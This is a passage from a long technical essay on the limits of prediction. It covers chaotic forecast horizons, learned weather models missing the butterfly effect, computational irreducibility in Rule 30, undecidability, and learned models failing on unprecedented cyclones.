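2. Does every process have a shortcut to its outcome, or do some have to run step by step before anyone can know how they end?
3. Do learned models stay accurate in conditions that are missing from their training data?
4. Can a predictor anticipate a physical mechanism that none of its models contains?
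5. Can experts predict the side effects of adding a species to an ecosystem or removing one?
6. Do small trials reveal the harms that appear only at large scale or after decades of accumulation?
7. Can a predictor tell when a question is outside its competence, or does it remain confident when it is wrong?
8. Can monitoring, reversible steps and safety margins prevent disasters that nobody predicted?
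9. As systems become more capable, do unforeseen harms become rarer, or do they move to the newest and most ambitious actions?

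## How far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

How far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system depends on how quickly small errors in the starting state grow.

### The horizon formula

Imagine two copies of the same chaotic system that start a tiny distance $d$ apart. On average, the distance between them after a time $t$ is

$$d(t) = d\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which tiny differences grow. If one copy is the real world and the other is a forecast, $d$ is the initial-state error. The forecast is useful until the gap reaches some tolerance $a$. Setting $d\,e^{\lambda T} = a$ and solving for $T$ gives

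$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{d}$$

If $a$ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, $T$ is the prediction horizon. A more intelligent predictor can reduce $d$ by measuring better or by inferring more from the same measurements, but $\lambda$ is a property of the system and does not depend on the predictor. Each tenfold reduction in $d$ adds about $2.3/\lambda$ to $T$.

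The meteorologists Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), put the doubling time of errors in today's weather forecasts at about a day. At that rate, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by about 3.3 days, and a thousand times more accurately by about ten. This calculation assumes that the forecaster has the right rules, so these are the gains from better measurement alone. It also sets no final limit, since each further tenfold improvement would add another 3.3 days as long as the growth rate stayed the same.

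### A dozen bounces of pinball

The calculation behind Heninger's pinball claim, published by AI Impacts, uses only school geometry. Three disks of radius $R = 2$ cm stand at least $L = 5$ cm apart on a flat, frictionless table. A ball heading for one disk along a line that misses its centre by a distance $b$ strikes it at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$. A second ball whose path differs by a tiny distance $db_0$ strikes at an angle that differs by $d\theta = db_0/(R\cos\theta)$.

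A bounce turns a ball through $2\theta$, so the two paths now spread apart at an angle of $2\,d\theta$. By the time the balls have travelled the distance $L$ to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

$$db_1 \;\ge\; 2L\,d\theta \;=\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 \;=\; 5\,db_0$$

The error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, so the Lyapunov exponent is at least $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce. The prediction is useless once the error is as large as a disk's radius, because the ball might then miss the disk.

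| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| A thousandth of an atom's width | 16 |

Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom instead of a tenth of a millimetre is a millionfold improvement in precision, but it extends the prediction by only about nine bounces. Another thousandfold improvement would add about four more. AI Impacts grants that a superintelligence with better cameras might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but treats twelve as a limit for any intelligence, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely without disturbing its velocity.

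That probably overstates what quantum physics forbids, because the effect of the principle shrinks as objects get heavier. By a rough calculation, the smallest workable error for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second is near $10^{-17}$ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces. Heat and the roughness of the disks would presumably spoil the aim long before that. The exact figure makes little difference to the argument, since even this ten-million-fold correction in precision adds only ten bounces.

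### When better measurements stop helping

Errors grow at roughly one rate in pinball but at many rates in the atmosphere, which contains motions of every size from planetary waves to gusts, with the smallest changing fastest. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) proposed that no observer could distinguish some fluids of this kind from random systems, even though they follow fixed rules. In these fluids, which show the butterfly effect in the strict sense, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the error cannot extend that time past a fixed limit.

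The reason is a sum that stays finite although it has infinitely many terms. Suppose an error has scrambled all the whirls in the air up to a certain size, and that it needs a time $\tau$ to scramble the largest whirls, which are twice as big. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, a whirl's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time it takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed, so it is proportional to the size to the power $2/3$. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. An error that begins in infinitely small whirls reaches the largest ones after

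$$T = \tau\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \dots) = \frac{\tau}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,\tau$$

For example, if the largest step took five days, the horizon would be about 13.5 days. The last three steps account for three quarters of that. If forecasters could already measure every whirl down to about a thousandth of the largest size, measuring all the smaller ones perfectly would extend the forecast by about three hours.

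The result depends on how quickly the small whirls turn over. If a whirl's speed fell in direct proportion to its size, every step would take the same time and the sum would grow without limit, as it does in pinball. According to Selz and Craig, observations of the real atmosphere show that the distribution of energy changes at about 400 km. Larger motions are close to the type without a limit, and smaller motions are close to Lorenz's type. The sum should therefore converge, but the simple version above can't be used to calculate the total time.

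The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that does not suit them. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) finds that, in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many motions can make the large-scale ones more predictable. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guarantees an eventual loss of predictability but doesn't give its rate, which was first estimated with very simple computer models.

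The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts comes from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report and list newer estimates. One study found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to represent storm clouds, errors levelled off after 17 days at middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

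These simulations also show how the error spreads. Selz and Craig ran a physics-based model called ICON on a 2.5 km grid, from starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's measurement error. The variance in wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in the first twelve hours, mostly in areas of rain and thunderstorms. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then carried the differences to larger scales, and after about two days the differences were doubling at the usual rate of roughly once a day.

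The starting errors in today's forecasts are too large for this process to matter much. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it takes over only when those errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) similarly concluded from simulations of two winter storms that errors in the large-scale starting state may often be what limits regional forecasts. A superhuman predictor could therefore extend forecasts by a few days by reducing starting errors, before reaching the point where more precision would add almost nothing. Estimates of the remaining limit come mainly from simulations, since nobody can run the real atmosphere twice.

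### Thirty days of skill, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer. They used GraphCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind that moves forward six hours at a time, and searched for better starting states with a method that works backwards from the forecast's errors:

1. Run GraphCast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather later did.
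3. Calculate how each number in the starting state contributed to the error.
4. Change the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and run the forecast again.
5. After many rounds, extend the forecast by a few days and repeat.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather. Those runs stayed above the usual threshold for a useful forecast until day 27.5 and were measurably better than the ordinary forecasts until day 33. The changes to the starting state were about as large as the typical error in estimating it, so the improved states were plausible.

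None of these runs was a forecast, because the method uses the weather it is supposed to predict. That is a large advantage in a chaotic system such as pinball. Each bounce magnifies differences in the ball's starting position another five times, so someone who films 20 bounces and knows the rules exactly can work out where the ball started to within about $10^{-16}$ metres, far more finely than any camera could measure it. The film does not help the player predict the next ball's path. Similarly, later weather contains information about today's atmosphere that no instrument can supply today. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no method for finding the improved states in real time.

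They claim only that such starting states exist. Even that would be surprising if small-scale errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, because GraphCast's one-degree grid omits the small scales. They suggest that small errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. Alternatively, the altered starting states may compensate for faults in GraphCast itself, in which case the long match is weaker evidence about the atmosphere.

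To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. The largest reduction in its errors was 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses and ignores some of the variables. But a correction that was purely about the atmosphere should have reduced Pangu-Weather's errors much more.

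In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged for 36 dates in 2017 and instead adjusted GraphCast separately for each date, using extra parameters equal to about 0.25% of the model's own. The ten-day error fell by 86%, about as much as when they changed only the starting state. When they adjusted both at once, the total improvement was much the same whichever adjustment contributed more. A good match to later weather therefore can't establish whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

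The next experiment kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Otherwise, the procedure could put the correction into GraphCast itself. Without this check, the altered starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%. Much of the original adjustment to the starting state had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own errors.

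The two models are only partly independent, because both learned from the same record of past weather and may share faults that comparing them cannot reveal. When Vonich and Hakim gave GraphCast a separate correction for each day of the forecast, the error over the ten days fell by 87%, compared with 79% when they changed only the starting state, but they could not tell how much of that reduction came from overfitting. They now say they are less certain that 30 days of agreement indicates a longer limit. The experiments show that large-scale forecasts still have substantial errors to remove, but they don't settle whether the two-week estimate is right.

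### Learned models without the butterfly

An earlier test gives another reason to be careful about inferring the atmosphere's limits from a learned model. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran the learned model Pangu-Weather and ICON from sets of five slightly different starting states. When the differences were as large as today's measurement errors, the forecasts spread apart in broadly the same way in both models. When the differences were a thousand times smaller, they grew explosively at first in ICON but not in Pangu-Weather. After three days, the variance between Pangu-Weather's runs was only about three times its starting value, and about 100,000 times smaller than the variance between ICON's. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's results implied that better measurements could extend forecasts without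 limit.

In the 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six learned or partly learned models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. None reproduced the effect in a physically sensible way. Some showed fast early growth, but it was spread evenly over the map and had no connection with rain. In two models, the growth disappeared when the same program ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, so it came from rounding errors. Because models with very different designs all failed, Selz and Craig suspected the training data.

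Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, using a toy atmosphere whose equations they knew. The toy atmosphere has 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, coupled to 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale processes. They trained 12 versions of one neural network, some on only the slow variables and some on both kinds, sampled at longer or shorter intervals.

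The network with the coarsest data, which most resembles a real learned weather model, forecast the slow variables well but had no butterfly effect. Its Lyapunov exponent for those variables was about eight times smaller than the true one. The network with complete data had roughly the right exponent, and its small errors grew explosively, much like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse-graining explains both the accuracy and the missing effect. A network trained without the small scales learns their average effect on the large ones without learning to amplify every small error.

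Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network had slow error growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network had fast, butterfly-like error growth and gave useful forecasts for only 2 days. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the toy atmosphere, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour network and adds error at each one. It also produced small-scale wind patterns that are barely present in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its fast error growth was the real butterfly effect.

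Their oddest result came from networks trained to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and physics-based equations become unstable when run in reverse. A network nevertheless reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. In the toy atmosphere, this ability disappeared when the training data were complete, so the networks had apparently learned a smoother, more reversible system than the real one.

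*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer models that produce a whole ensemble with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four, uncertainty moved from small scales to large ones over time, as it should. The paper also reports that the models reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale uncertainty poorly, but the evidence comes mostly from one model, NeuralGCM. The other three began with so much small-scale spread that there was no room for it to grow.

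A learned model can give better forecasts than a physics-based one and still give a wrong estimate of how much further ahead it could forecast with better measurements. This does little harm at present, because the spread of its forecasts is roughly right for starting errors of today's size. If measurements became a thousand times better, a predictor that relied on such a model could become badly overconfident about forecasts several weeks ahead. A superhuman predictor could avoid this by checking its horizon against a detailed physics-based model, but that would take far more computing. Each of Selz and Craig's experiments with Pangu-Weather took 16 core-hours, while the detailed ICON experiment took 1.3 million.

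### Disasters that depend on the details

Past the horizon, a predictor can still estimate how likely different outcomes are. Nobody can say where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but the share of balls still between the disks falls by a nearly constant factor with each bounce, so a predictor can calculate the chance that a ball lasts for ten. Weather records likewise give the usual range of temperatures for a July day years ahead. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a climate projection estimates how such statistics change when greenhouse gases or land use change, rather than the weather on a particular day decades from now.

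Chaos guarantees that any action will have consequences that nobody can trace. If the butterfly effect is real, the warm air from a refrigerator factory will change the details of the weather across the planet within a few weeks. A later hurricane may then hit a city that it would otherwise have missed. In one sense the factory caused that disaster, and no predictor could have foreseen it. But the warm air was just as likely to steer a hurricane away from a city. A predictor that left its estimate of the hurricane risk unchanged therefore gave the probability that the facts warranted, and its forecast was not flawed for lack of foresight.

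Unlike the slow damage to soil, the harm from a burst tank of refrigeration gas depends on the details, because the wind direction determines whether the gas reaches a town. A month ahead, the best forecast may be that the wind blows towards the town on 8% of days at that time of year. That forecast is enough for the owners to decide where to put the tank, and if they still put it upwind of the town, they are accepting a known risk.

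The details matter most in a multistable system. If the weather in a few critical weeks decided whether the soil bacteria recovered or permanently collapsed, the best possible forecast might be a 30% chance of collapse. A predictor that gave this figure would have foreseen the danger, even though it couldn't predict which outcome would occur.

For chaos to produce an unforeseen disaster, the predictor must also have the odds wrong. It might not know that a lasting collapse is possible, or it might use a model whose forecasts spread apart too slowly. The action might also change the odds themselves. Lecture notes from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste describe such a change in Lorenz's simple equations for a fluid heated from below. As one number in the equations rises, chaotic behaviour alternates with regular cycles and with irregular switching between the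 two. Averages from the old conditions would be a poor guide to the new ones. A predictor with the right equations could work out the new averages, but it would usually need enough computing power to run the equations from many starting states.

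## Whether every process has a shortcut to its outcome

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Even a predictor that knew the starting state and the rules perfectly might face a different limit, if the only way to find a process's outcome were to work through every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such a process computationally irreducible. His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule.

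### Six jumps instead of a thousand steps

In the simplest automata, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. If $x_i(t)$ is the colour of cell $i$ at step $t$, then

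$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t) + x_{i+1}(t) \pmod 2$$

where "mod 2" means that $1+1=0$. Applying the rule twice gives

$$x_i(t+2) = x_{i-2}(t) + 2x_i(t) + x_{i+2}(t) = x_{i-2}(t) + x_{i+2}(t) \pmod 2$$

The middle cell enters the sum twice and cancels, so two steps have the same effect as one step with neighbours two cells away. Likewise, four steps have the same effect as one jump with neighbours four cells away, and so on for every power of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps can replace 1,000 steps.

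Rule 90, started from a single black cell, draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers in black. In row $t$, the cell at position $2k-t$ from the centre is black exactly when $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd. By Lucas's theorem, $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd exactly when $t$ has a 1 in every binary place where $k$ does. Running the rule to row 1,000 takes roughly a million cell updates, but the colour of that row's centre cell, where $k = 500$, can be found by comparing ten binary digits. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 500 is 0111110100, which has a 1 in the sixth place from the left where 1,000 has a 0, so the cell is white.

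Rule 30 differs from such rules by one term. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the colours of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, the new colour is $p + q + r + qr$ (mod 2). Without the product $qr$, this would be rule 150, which has shortcuts much like those of rule 90. The product prevents the cancellation that makes those shortcuts possible. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a formula for rule 22, which also has a product term, so such a term doesn't always prevent a shortcut. But nobody has found a shortcut for the centre column that rule 30 produces from a single black cell, and the column looks random.

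Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the center column of the Rule 30 cellular automaton: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the $n$th cell always takes at least about $n$ operations. The third question is a test of irreducibility. Running the rule directly takes about $n^2$ operations.

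### The search up to late 2026

Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of an independent project on these problems, listed all three questions as open in October 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) makes related progress by proving that no column of the pattern ever becomes permanently black or permanently white if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. The proof does not rule out longer repeating cycles. Condrey used the AI model Claude Opus 5 for drafting, scripts and finding references, but reports deriving and checking the theorems himself.

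Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, studied the diagonals parallel to the right edge of the pattern, which do have shortcuts. Each repeats with a period that is a power of two. The $n$th cell of the eighth diagonal, for instance, is

$$\binom{n+10}{14} + \binom{n+1}{9} + \binom{n}{16} \pmod 2$$

which repeats every 32 rows. However, the centre column crosses a new diagonal in every row, and the periods grow without limit. The 54th diagonal already takes 4,194,304 rows to repeat, according to the project's website. Nersissian stresses that using such a formula is cheap once somebody supplies it, but constructing it is a separate cost.

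He also ruled out some simple shortcuts, such as a small machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of $n$ from right to left and outputs the colour of the $n$th cell. Two states are enough for some patterned sequences, but a machine would need at least 8,191 to reproduce the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column. This doesn't rule out larger machines or other methods.

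### No shortcut known, and no shortcut possible

A formal definition makes clear what a proof of irreducibility would have to establish. Let $S(n)$ be the number of operations that direct running needs to reach step $n$, and let $T_A(n)$ be the number that another method $A$ needs to find the same outcome. The process is irreducible, in a strict sense, if for every method $A$ that always gives the right answer there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

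$$T_A(n) \ge c\,S(n) \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n$$

By this standard, a method that found rule 30's $n$th centre cell in about $n^{1.5}$ operations would show that the column is reducible, although Wolfram's third question would remain open. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) says that any improvement on $n^2$ would be interesting, but does not prove a minimum number of operations.

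Irreducibility is easy to define incorrectly. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) describes it in words as the absence of any method much more efficient than simulation. That description is fine, but the paper's formula requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the running time. No fixed rule can satisfy this over long runs, because the rule itself is a short program that produces the output, and its length doesn't grow with the running time.

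The evidence that rule 30 is irreducible consists mainly of failed searches for a shortcut. Wolfram tried statistical tests, large families of simple programs and neural networks without finding a regularity he could use. He strongly suspects that none exists, but acknowledges that such claims are very hard to prove and that almost all known lower bounds on computing effort are weak.

A shortcut can exist even if long searches have failed to find it. According to Wolfram, people assumed until the 1990s that finding the $n$th digit of π meant computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid this. The effort still grows at least in proportion to $n$. AI may also make a long record of failure weaker evidence that no shortcut exists. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its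 AI system Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Two independent groups said they had full confidence in the proof. The questions about Rule 30 are about forty years old and have probably had much less attention than the Riemann hypothesis.

There is a proof that not every process has a shortcut. Suppose a method could work out what any program would print after $T$ steps while using far fewer than $T$ steps. A programmer could then write a program that uses the method to predict its own output and prints the opposite. Because the method is quick, the program would finish within $T$ steps, and the prediction would be wrong. So no method can correctly predict the output of every program in far fewer steps than running it would take.

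This also affects some automata, such as rule 110, which is universal, meaning that it can imitate any computer if given the right starting row. So no method can shorten its work from every starting row as drastically as the six jumps shorten rule 90's. But as Wolfram notes, universality only means that suitable starting rows exist. It doesn't establish how hard it is to predict the outcome from any particular row.

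Even an irreducible process may be predictable, because a predictor that can't skip steps may still compute them faster than they occur in nature. If a model of soil bacteria advances one day at a time and a computer needs one second for each day, the computer can simulate thirty years in about three hours. Irreducibility matters most for processes that are too large or too fast to simulate step by step.

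### Moore's particle

Without a time limit, the contrarian program leads to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990), by the physicist Cristopher Moore, extended this to motion by showing that a particle moving in three dimensions under fixed forces can be equivalent to a computer. Questions about the particle's long-run behaviour are therefore undecidable, even for someone who knows exactly where it started.

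In simplified form, the step from computers to motion works like this:

1. Take a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape.
2. Use the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first, as the binary digits of a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Use the symbol under the head and those to its right as the digits of a number $y$. The whole tape is now a point in a square.
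3. Give each internal state of the machine its own square. If the head reads $b$, writes $b'$ and moves right, the point moves to
$$x' = \frac{b' + x}{2}, \qquad y' = 2y - b$$
and jumps to the square for the machine's new state. Moves to the left work the other way round.
4. Reserve one square for the state in which the machine has stopped. The point enters that square exactly when the program halts.

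No algorithm can always tell whether the point will enter the last square, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Each move stretches the square in one direction and squeezes it in the other, and suitable forces can do the same to the possible paths of a moving particle.

The logic is sound, but it requires the particle's position to be exact to infinitely many digits. If the square were a metre wide, the width of an atom would be at about the 33rd binary digit of the position. Heat would randomize the later digits, and each move to the right doubles any error in $y$, so a real particle would stop following the program after a few dozen steps at most. The theorem also doesn't apply to a computer with limited memory, which has a finite number of possible states and must eventually stop or repeat itself, though finding out which could still take an extremely long time.

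The word "ever" also matters. Whether soil bacteria will ever collapse might be undecidable in some idealised model, but a computer that can run the model can determine whether they will collapse within thirty years by simulating thirty years. The theorem concerns a single algorithm that must be right about every starting point, and many particular cases are easy, such as whether a program consisting of the instruction "print 7" will stop.

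Undecidability rules out a universal safety checker. If an AI system had to determine whether any given design could ever enter a dangerous state, it would give a wrong answer or no answer for some designs, however intelligent it was. It could avoid the problem by considering only designs simple enough to analyse, or by certifying safety only for a fixed period.

### What averages can and cannot recover

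The main way around irreducibility is coarse-graining. According to *Prediction* (2010), physicists can make predictions despite irreducibility because they seek only approximate answers.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on automata. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single large cell, and looked for a new rule that the large cells follow. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains the condition that such a rule must meet. Coarse-graining the start and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and coarse-graining the end. For blocks of $N$ cells,

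$$g(P(x)) = P(f^N(x))$$

where $f$ is the original rule, $P$ is the coarse-graining, and one step of the new rule $g$ covers $N$ steps of $f$.

The case of rule 146 can be checked by hand. A cell turns black if all three cells are black, or if it is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black. From a random start, this rule produces a disordered pattern. We can group the cells in threes and count a block as black only if all three of its cells are. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row, which can only come from seven, which can only come from nine. So after three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, whose future is easy to calculate.

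The new description immediately discards 82% of the information, because a random block of three cells carries 3 bits and knowing only whether it is solid black provides about 0.54 bits. At the start, one block in eight is solid black, and after a single coarse step, one in 512 is. The resulting forecast, that almost no blocks are solid black, is correct but leaves out the disordered pattern that still fills the row.

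Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 110 was among them, so even a universal system can have simple, predictable large-scale behaviour. The sixteen exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had only lacked the computing power to find suitable blocks for these. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the chance of finding a coarse rule approaches certainty as the blocks get larger, because large-scale rules tend to be very simple. But larger blocks can also discard more information, and even a rule that turns every block white counts as an exact coarse-graining.

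This is a good reply to the claim that irreducible systems are unpredictable in every respect. But a coarse model protects against unforeseen disasters only where the harm depends on averages. If the soil bacteria died only in a few rare pockets of high concentration, the model would not show the danger, just as the block description of rule 146 leaves out the mixed blocks.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also had the exact fine-scale rule, which they needed to check the coarse one. A predictor that doesn't know about the reaction on dust can't check its coarse model this way.

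### Predictors inside the world they predict

So far, the predictor has been assumed to be outside the system it predicts. But a real AI system is part of the world, and its forecasts can change what happens. David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) proves limits on any such predictor, whatever the laws of physics and however much computing power it has.

Wolpert's "inference device" has a setup, which includes the question and any data, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some setup guarantees the right conclusion in every possible world with that setup. No device can infer everything, because none can correctly answer the question "Will your conclusion be no?" Concluding yes would be wrong because the device didn't conclude no, and concluding no would be wrong because it did.

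A second result concerns two devices that people can set up independently of each other. If each could infer the other's conclusion, someone could set up the first to match the second's conclusion and the second to contradict the first's. With $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as the two conclusions, this would require

$$Y_1 = Y_2 \quad \text{and} \quad Y_2 = \text{not } Y_1$$

which is impossible. At most one of the two can infer the other, so no world can contain two independent predictors that are both infallible about everything.

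The proofs are short and hard to dispute, but they assume that the device must answer yes or no and be right with certainty. A predictor that gave a probability of 50% to its own next answer would not contradict itself. Numerical forecasts can sometimes avoid contradiction too, as the forecast of 8,000 cars on the bridge did.

For accidents, the most useful forecasts are conditional. Suppose regulators will ban the new refrigerant if the AI system predicts its release, and allow it otherwise. The system then can't correctly announce whether the release will happen. It can still correctly announce that the gas would destroy soil bacteria if somebody released it, which is all the regulators need to know. Wolpert's theorems don't rule out such a forecast unless the state of the soil depends on the system's answer.

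Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a more specific claim about self-knowledge, that no algorithm can in general verify its own prediction horizon. His agent has a reasoning system, a predictor, and an internal model that represents both of them incompletely. The horizon is the longest time for which the predictor's error stays below a tolerance $\delta$ from every starting state:

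$$T_A = \sup\{\,t : d(F^\tau(x), P^\tau(x)) < \delta \ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } \tau \le t\,\}$$

Here $F$ is the true rule of the environment, $P$ is the predictor's version of it, and $d$ measures the distance between the real and predicted states. Ganguly argues that no consistent reasoning system can compute $T_A$ for arbitrary chaotic environments. Such a system would have to decide for every $t$ whether the error stays within bounds, a task he links to the halting problem. He also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system capable of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

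The argument is only a sketch, and it lacks the crucial step. To show that a problem is as hard as the halting problem, one has to turn any program into a case of it, as Moore's construction does, but Ganguly doesn't do this. His focus on chaos also seems to weaken his case. In a chaotic environment, the error is bound to pass the tolerance eventually, so an agent with the exact rule $F$ could check one step, then two, and so on until it found where that happens. This assumes that the possible states fill a bounded region and that the error never exactly equals the tolerance, but neither assumption seems to help Ganguly's case. Gödel's theorem doesn't supply the missing step either, since a system that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove that a particular error stays below 1%.

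The argument does work without chaos. An environment could match the agent's model for as long as some hidden program keeps running, and depart from it if the program stops. Deciding whether the model will stay accurate forever then means deciding whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. Like Moore's result, this depends on an unlimited future.

Over limited times, a real agent's difficulty is that it doesn't have $F$. If it did, it would use $F$ to make its predictions, and there would be no model error to measure. It can only compare its forecasts with what later happens, which it can't do for an unprecedented action until someone has taken it.

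## Whether learned models stay accurate in conditions they have never seen

A predictor that lacks a system's exact rules must infer approximate ones from past cases, and a new action may be unlike any of those cases. Weather forecasting is a convenient test of this approach because temperature and wind records are broken every year and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued over whether learned weather models can forecast such records as well as physics-based models.

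Most of the learned models in the dispute were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. On average, their forecasts were already at least as good as the best physics-based ones. But record-breaking weather is so rare that average scores are a poor measure of how well the models predict it.

### A model that had never seen a major cyclone

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, a learned model, on storms stronger than any in its training data. They took ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment when the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all the tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top of a five-step scale. It also removed a quarter of the data,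 so they trained a control version on a set of the same size, with other moments removed at random. All versions then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The control version did about as well as the one trained on everything. Both forecast the storms' growth fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong cyclones, growth slowed sharply near the 988 limit and the pressure barely fell below 980, well short of the 970 that marks Category 5 in these data. When Sun and colleagues started this version from a storm already stronger than any it had trained on, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

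This version forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones as well as the others did. Its usual scores would therefore not have revealed the problem, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were wrong. Anyone relying on them would have prepared for a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

The training data still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, from storms in the middle latitudes, but these did not help the model forecast tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the air, whereas tropical cyclones run on the heat that condensing water releases, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Training on tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. Versions trained without strong cyclones from one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, still forecast that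 every tested storm there would strengthen, and in many of these forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the fully trained model.

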